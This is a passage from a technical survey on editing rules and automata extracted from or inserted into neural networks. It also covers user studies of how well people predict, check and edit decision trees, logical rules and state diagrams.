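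In the automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s, reading a 1 in Even leads to Odd. With $H = 8$, the unit for Odd receives $-4 + 8 = 4$ and rises to 0.98. The unit for Even and the output unit each receive $-4 - 8 = -12$ and fall almost to 0, so the network is in Odd and rejects the string.

Suppose an analyst wants a 1 in Odd to leave the automaton in Odd. This takes three changes to the weights for that state and symbol:

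| Weight from Odd, on reading 1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| to Even | $+H$ | 0 |
| to Odd | $-H$ | $+H$ |
| to the output | $+H$ | $-H$ |

All other transitions use different weights, so they don't change. The edit is as exact as changing an entry in the automaton's table, as long as $H$ is large enough. If $H$ is too small, units that should be off interfere with the others, and the errors build up over long sequences. Omlin and Giles proved that, for every automaton, some finite $H$ makes the network decide exactly as the automaton does on sequences of any length. They built a network from a random automaton with 100 states and tested it on 1,000 sequences of 1,000 symbols. The network performed poorly at low values of $H$, improved sharply between 5 and 6, and made no errors above 6.3.

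This guarantee covers networks built from an automaton. An ordinary trained network has no separate unit for each state, so the doctor could not find three weights to change. The hospital could build a new network from the edited automaton, but that network would lack everything the extraction missed.

### Training after the rules are in place

Further training might restore some of what is missing. In *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints* (1992), Omlin and Giles inserted known transitions into a network before training it on examples. Even weak hints seemed to cut training time by about a factor of ten. In *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules in Dynamically Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993), they discussed a full cycle of inserting rules, training the network, and extracting an automaton to check the rules. In *Extracting Refined Rules from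 Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), Towell and Shavlik described the same steps for refining existing knowledge with neural networks in general.

In *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles then tested what happens when some of the inserted rules are wrong. They inserted correct and incorrect rules for a randomly generated grammar into a network, trained it to recognize that grammar, and compared the inserted rules with the automaton they extracted after training. The network had kept the correct rules and corrected the wrong ones.

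That result helps someone with unreliable rules and reliable data, but the doctor has the opposite problem. If the hospital's training records link cancelled prescriptions to a higher risk, they contradict the doctor's edit, and further training would tend to remove it as an error. The inserted weights are only a starting point, so the edit is not guaranteed to survive. Before training further, the hospital would have to correct or remove the records that contradict it.

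### A network that can be read as rules

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, train a network with a special design so that a program can translate its weights into logical rules and edited rules back into weights. Units in the first layer act as "and" gates and units in the second as "or" gates. Each input $x_i$ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and each unit computes

$$y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

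where $\delta$ is 1 for "and" and −1 for "or". After training, a program removes connections that the policy doesn't need and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. In an "and" unit, a weight of 6 means that a condition must be true, −6 means that it must be false, and 0 means that it doesn't matter.

Under one of the rules edited by Baugh and colleagues, an agent operates the object in front of it if conditions $a_1$ and $a_{12}$ are true and $a_3$ is false. The weights are 6, 6 and −6, and $\beta$ is $6 - 18 = -12$. If all three conditions are met, the total is $18 - 12 = 6$ and the unit's output is 1. If one fails, the total is $6 - 12 = -6$ and the output is −1. To add a condition, a person changes a weight from 0 to 6 or −6, and $\beta$ follows from the formula. Baugh and colleagues prove that the rounded network and the rules always agree, provided the policy picks one definite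 action in each situation.

Baugh and colleagues tried this on a game in which an agent has to pass through three doors to reach a goal. They then made two versions with different endings. In one, the agent had to operate the goal from the cell in front of it, and in the other, while standing on it. A conventional network trained on the original game failed both versions. They edited the extracted rules by hand and translated them back into weights. The edited networks completed both versions in the fewest possible steps without retraining.

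The edit is guaranteed to hold, and unedited rules keep their weights. The losses occur earlier, when the program rounds the weights. Of 32 training runs on the door game, 26 learned to finish it, and the program could translate 25 of those. In the remaining one, rounding changed weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 all to 6, so minor conditions counted as much as the main one and the network chose two actions at once. In Blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8% after processing, and the policy's preferred action differed from a reference policy's in 28% of situations, up from 20%.

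The method is also hard to apply to existing models. A network of another design must first be distilled into this design, as Baugh and colleagues did for a taxi game. After rounding, the distilled policies failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of 300 starting positions. In the door game, a separate neural network computes conditions such as $a_1$ from the screen. Someone has to work out what these conditions mean, and the two-way translation doesn't cover that network. The design also has no hidden state to carry information from one step to the next.

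### Starting a state-space model from an automaton

Fishell and colleagues build an automaton into a recurrent model and then train the model on a task that the automaton can't perform. The model follows

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,\mu(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

Each automaton state is a vector with a single 1, and $A$ initially leaves the state unchanged. The input $\mu(t)$ identifies the current state and symbol together, and selects the column of $B$ that holds the new state minus the old one. $C$ converts the state into an output. If Even is (1, 0) and Odd is (0, 1), the column for reading a 1 in Even is (−1, 1), and adding it to (1, 0) gives (0, 1). To keep the automaton in Odd when it reads a 1 there, an analyst replaces the column for that transition, (1, −1), with (0, 0). At this stage the model matches the automaton exactly, and the edit affects no other transition.

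The program then adds small random numbers to the zeros in the matrices to make training smoother. Fishell and colleagues started from automata that decide which of several users may use a shared resource. In the new task, no user could receive more than three grants above the average so far, a rule that a finite automaton can't track over an unlimited history. Models that started from an automaton reached 90% accuracy an average of 243 passes through the data earlier than models with random starting weights. In one case with five users, the model that started from an automaton was almost perfect after 300 passes, while the randomly started one was 60% accurate after 950.

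These results show that an automaton is a useful starting point, but they do not show that an edit survives training. The new task was designed to contradict the old automaton, and Fishell and colleagues measured accuracy on that task rather than which transitions remained. Freezing the edited column of $B$ would not be enough to preserve the edit, because training also changes $A$ and $C$.

The size of $B$ is another obstacle, because it needs a column for every pair of state and symbol. Some models for five or six users ran out of memory on a graphics processor with 10 gigabytes. If the doctor's automaton had to track 400 pairs of states and the hospital's records contained 1,000 kinds of entry, $B$ would have 400,000 columns of 400 numbers each, or 160 million weights.

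## Whether people can understand and edit these representations

A program can carry an edit into a model exactly, and the edit can still be a mistake because the person who chose it misread the tree or automaton. To edit safely, the credit officer needs four abilities, which studies measure separately:

| Ability | Question for the officer |
|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Will the tree approve this applicant? |
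| Finding errors | Which applicants does the tree decide wrongly? |
| Foreseeing the effect of a change | Whose decisions will change if I edit this leaf? |
| Making a change that helps | Does the edited tree do what I wanted? |

A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. A loan officer can predict any decision made by a tree with 500 leaves by following the path for that applicant, yet never notice that another leaf approves applicants with huge debts.

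The usual test of prediction is forward simulation, in which participants see a case and an explanation and guess the model's decision. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses 20 such trials per person, and notes that they measure only one of several kinds of understanding. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also uses counterfactual simulation, in which participants change one feature of a case to get a different output. This resembles predicting the effect of an edit, but the participant changes one applicant's details, and so only one decision, while the officer edits a rule in the model that can affect thousands.

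### Predicting outputs and noticing mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the formula's coefficients and others did not. All versions of the formula made the same predictions for the apartments used to compare the groups.

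People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, and people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst. But seeing the formula made people less likely to correct its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to this price than those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

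Participants who saw the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. When participants had to estimate every price before seeing the model, those shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage almost disappeared. An editing tool should therefore probably point out unusual cases, although these participants were laypeople reading a formula, and experts reading a tree may respond differently.

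People can usually answer simple questions about a rule. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) presented loan and fraud models in four forms, and participants correctly answered 92–100% of questions about how a given condition affected the prediction. In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), participants read logical rules extracted from a robot's neural network and guessed which of two steering angles it would choose. They did better than chance, but the paper calls this a minimal experiment.

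### Checking a whole set of rules

Finding an error means considering every case that the rules allow. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 people, using signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. Participants had to decide whether every route that obeyed the rules would win a simple game of capture the flag, at least one such route would lose, or no route obeyed the rules.

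Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were mostly right about valid rule sets and mostly wrong about those that permitted a loss. The rule sets appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

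Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, ran a follow-up with 55 people and two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before calling the rules valid, or one losing route before calling them invalid. Their accuracy was 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for people who only read the rules, but the difference was not significant. Drawing the routes roughly doubled the time they took. Three winning routes do not rule out a losing one, and Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing routes may have kept participants focused on only some of the possibilities.

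Examples helped more when a program chose them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, used regular expressions, a compact notation for the languages that finite automata recognize. One group read four candidate expressions and picked the one that matched a description, or answered that none did. Two other groups judged whether example strings fitted the description, and the program eliminated candidates that conflicted with their answers. With 50 people in each group, the shares who reached the right result were:

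| Task | Reading the expressions | Judging examples, expressions visible | Judging examples, expressions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The gains on the first task and on dates were statistically significant for both groups that judged examples. Thirteen people in the reading group regularly used regular expressions, but none of them got both tasks right. Many readers of the a-and-b expressions chose one that wrongly rejected every string of odd length.

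The same approach would suit edited automata. The doctor could judge patient records for which the edit changed the automaton's output, instead of studying the diagram. Prasad and colleagues did not test this on automata extracted from networks.

### Why size is a poor substitute

Counting nodes or rules is much easier than recruiting readers. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, and none had tested this claim on anyone but its own authors.

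In their own experiment, neither the number of symbols (17 to 49) nor the depth of nesting predicted whether people answered correctly. Hurley and colleagues found the same with 43 to 97 symbols. Size could still matter over a wider range, since nobody can read a tree with 57,826 nodes. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets in his experiment were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". Short representations can also be unclear. The correct expression for the strings of a and b has only 15 characters, but 78% of the people who read the candidates failed to choose it.

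The measured size of a model also depends on which parts the researcher counts. In the comparison of forest surrogates by Mairhöfer and colleagues, a method called GUIDE often produced a tree with no tests. Its count was zero, but a reader still had to understand a regression formula for the whole dataset. The tree with 705,432 leaves, which represents a vote of 21 conditions, can be written as "at least 11 of 21".

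Readers' choices also varied by profession. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, finance and risk staff chose one form of rule in 57% of assessments, compared with 18% for AI researchers.

### Debugging recurrent networks with a state diagram

In *DeepSeer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether an extracted automaton helps people find faults in a recurrent network. Their tool groups the network's hidden states into 40 automaton states and draws these as a diagram. It also shows the words associated with each state and the network's provisional prediction after every word.

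The participants were 28 graduate students with some experience of machine learning. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a popular tool that scores each word's influence by fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. Each participant examined one of two networks, which either detected insincere questions or sorted news by topic. They had 30 minutes to describe its behaviour and 10 minutes to explain five of its errors:

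| Measure | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights into the network, whole group | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations of five errors, per person | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words wrongly blamed for an error, per person | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Mental demand, median on a 7-point scale | 5 | 4 |

One DeepSeer user noticed that "football" first led the network to predict sport, but "UK" then moved it to a state for world news, where it stayed. LIME scores words separately, so it can't show this sequence.

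It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the automaton. All 14 DeepSeer users found the word-by-word predictions useful, while 11 found the diagram useful and four found it at least slightly overwhelming. LIME is designed to explain single predictions, so it was a weak baseline for explaining the network's overall behaviour. Wang and colleagues also judged the explanations against their own diagnoses, which they had made after inspecting the hidden states, and this may have favoured DeepSeer because it displays those states. Participants suggested ways to improve the networks, but nobody edited the automaton or tested whether the suggestions worked.

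### Letting people rewrite a tree

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) first asked 14 people at a university to write decision rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Each person received a guideline rule and could see how accurate their own rule was. Most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even though the guideline was more accurate. They struggled to improve their rules through repeated editing and often asked for help with thresholds, such as what counts as normal blood pressure.

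Chen and colleagues then built CoExplain, which turns a user's tree into a neural network. If $p$ and $q$ are 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise, the network calculates

$$p \text{ and } q = \max(0,\, p + q - 1), \qquad p \text{ or } q = \min(1,\, p + q)$$

Training requires the network to test thresholds with a smooth curve instead of a sudden jump, so its output may differ slightly from the tree's near a threshold. CoExplain can then train the network to improve either the thresholds alone or the whole structure, with penalties for departing from the user's version. It extracts a new tree from the trained network, which the user can accept in full or in part. In the main study, these trees matched their networks on about 97% of inputs.

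The main study had 43 participants: 15 could only read a tree, 14 edited one by hand and 14 edited one with CoExplain. Chen and colleagues deliberately trained the original model on data that followed different patterns from the guideline. For each of the three tasks, participants guessed the AI's output in 20 cases, first without the tree and then with it:

| Average result | Reading only | Editing by hand | Editing with CoExplain |
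|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses with the tree in view, by task | 62–77% | 88–93% | 88–94% |
| Accuracy on the original model's kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Steps needed to turn the tree into the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | none | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

Editing made people better at predicting the AI and brought the AI closer to the guideline. It lowered accuracy on the original kind of data and had no statistically significant overall effect on accuracy for the guideline's data.

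The gain in understanding is hard to interpret because the groups predicted different models. Participants who edited predicted an AI built from their own rules, while those who only read predicted one that conflicted with the guideline they had just learned. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The results therefore don't show that editing an extracted tree helps people understand the model it came from. The group that edited by hand also appears to be the same 14 people who took part in the first study, since the main analysis uses their guesses. If so, the assignment to groups was not fully random.

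Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits. Some had good reasons for accepting them, but one student accepted a heart-rate threshold because she did not know the normal range. Another noticed that CoExplain kept rejecting age as a factor and wondered whether to just follow it.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to get the same result by labelling examples. On the heart disease data, matching the result of CoExplain's users took 148 labels, or about 16 minutes. An older system, EluciDebug, let people change how much weight an email classifier gave to particular words. According to Teso and colleagues, it helped users understand the classifier and adapt it faster.

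### Names for states and conditions

An extraction program labels the states of the automaton it produces with numbers. If the automaton has only two states and two symbols, a reader can soon work out that state 0 means "even". But a doctor who sees that a prescription moves a patient from state 4 to state 7 learns almost nothing, because the numbers don't describe the patient's condition.

DeepSeer labels each state with the words and phrases that most often lead to it, and colours it by the prediction that usually follows. In a network that detects abusive comments, state 39 has labels such as "stupid" and "idiot" and has the colour for negative predictions. In the training data, the network gave a negative prediction in this state 39,948 times and a positive one 5,046 times, so the colour doesn't match the network's prediction for 11% of visits.

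Meaningful names can also mislead. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists read specifications in a formal language. When the specifications referred to real things, the readers tended to rely on what they knew about those things instead of following the logic. A doctor checking an automaton for faults may assume that it leaves a state called "taking blood thinners" when the prescription is cancelled, and so miss the fault if it stays there.

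Language models can write labels quickly, but Chen and colleagues warn that the models' explanations may be invented, and Prasad and colleagues also consider such descriptions unreliable. An analyst can check a label against new records. Suppose 95% of patients in a state called "recent surgery" have had recent surgery, but only 40% of all recent surgery patients reach that state. The label is then true of nearly everyone in the state but leaves out the other conditions for reaching it.

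### Edits by domain experts

None of these studies measured how well doctors, credit officers or other domain experts edit an automaton extracted from a recurrent network or a tree extracted from an ensemble. DeepSeer's users only read the automaton. Chen and colleagues studied mostly lay users, with trees at most four tests deep, and note that recurrent networks and ensembles would first need a suitable intermediate representation. The doctors who used GAM Changer edited models trained directly on data, and the people who improved Karel programs were trying only to raise a score.

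The studies also didn't ask anyone to predict the side effects of an edit. A hospital could test this by showing doctors 40 patient records and a proposed change to an automaton, then asking which predictions would change. It could then let the doctors make their own edits, and score separately whether each edit made the intended change and whether it preserved the other outputs. The task may be hard even for a two-state automaton, in which redirecting one arrow can change about half of all outcomes.
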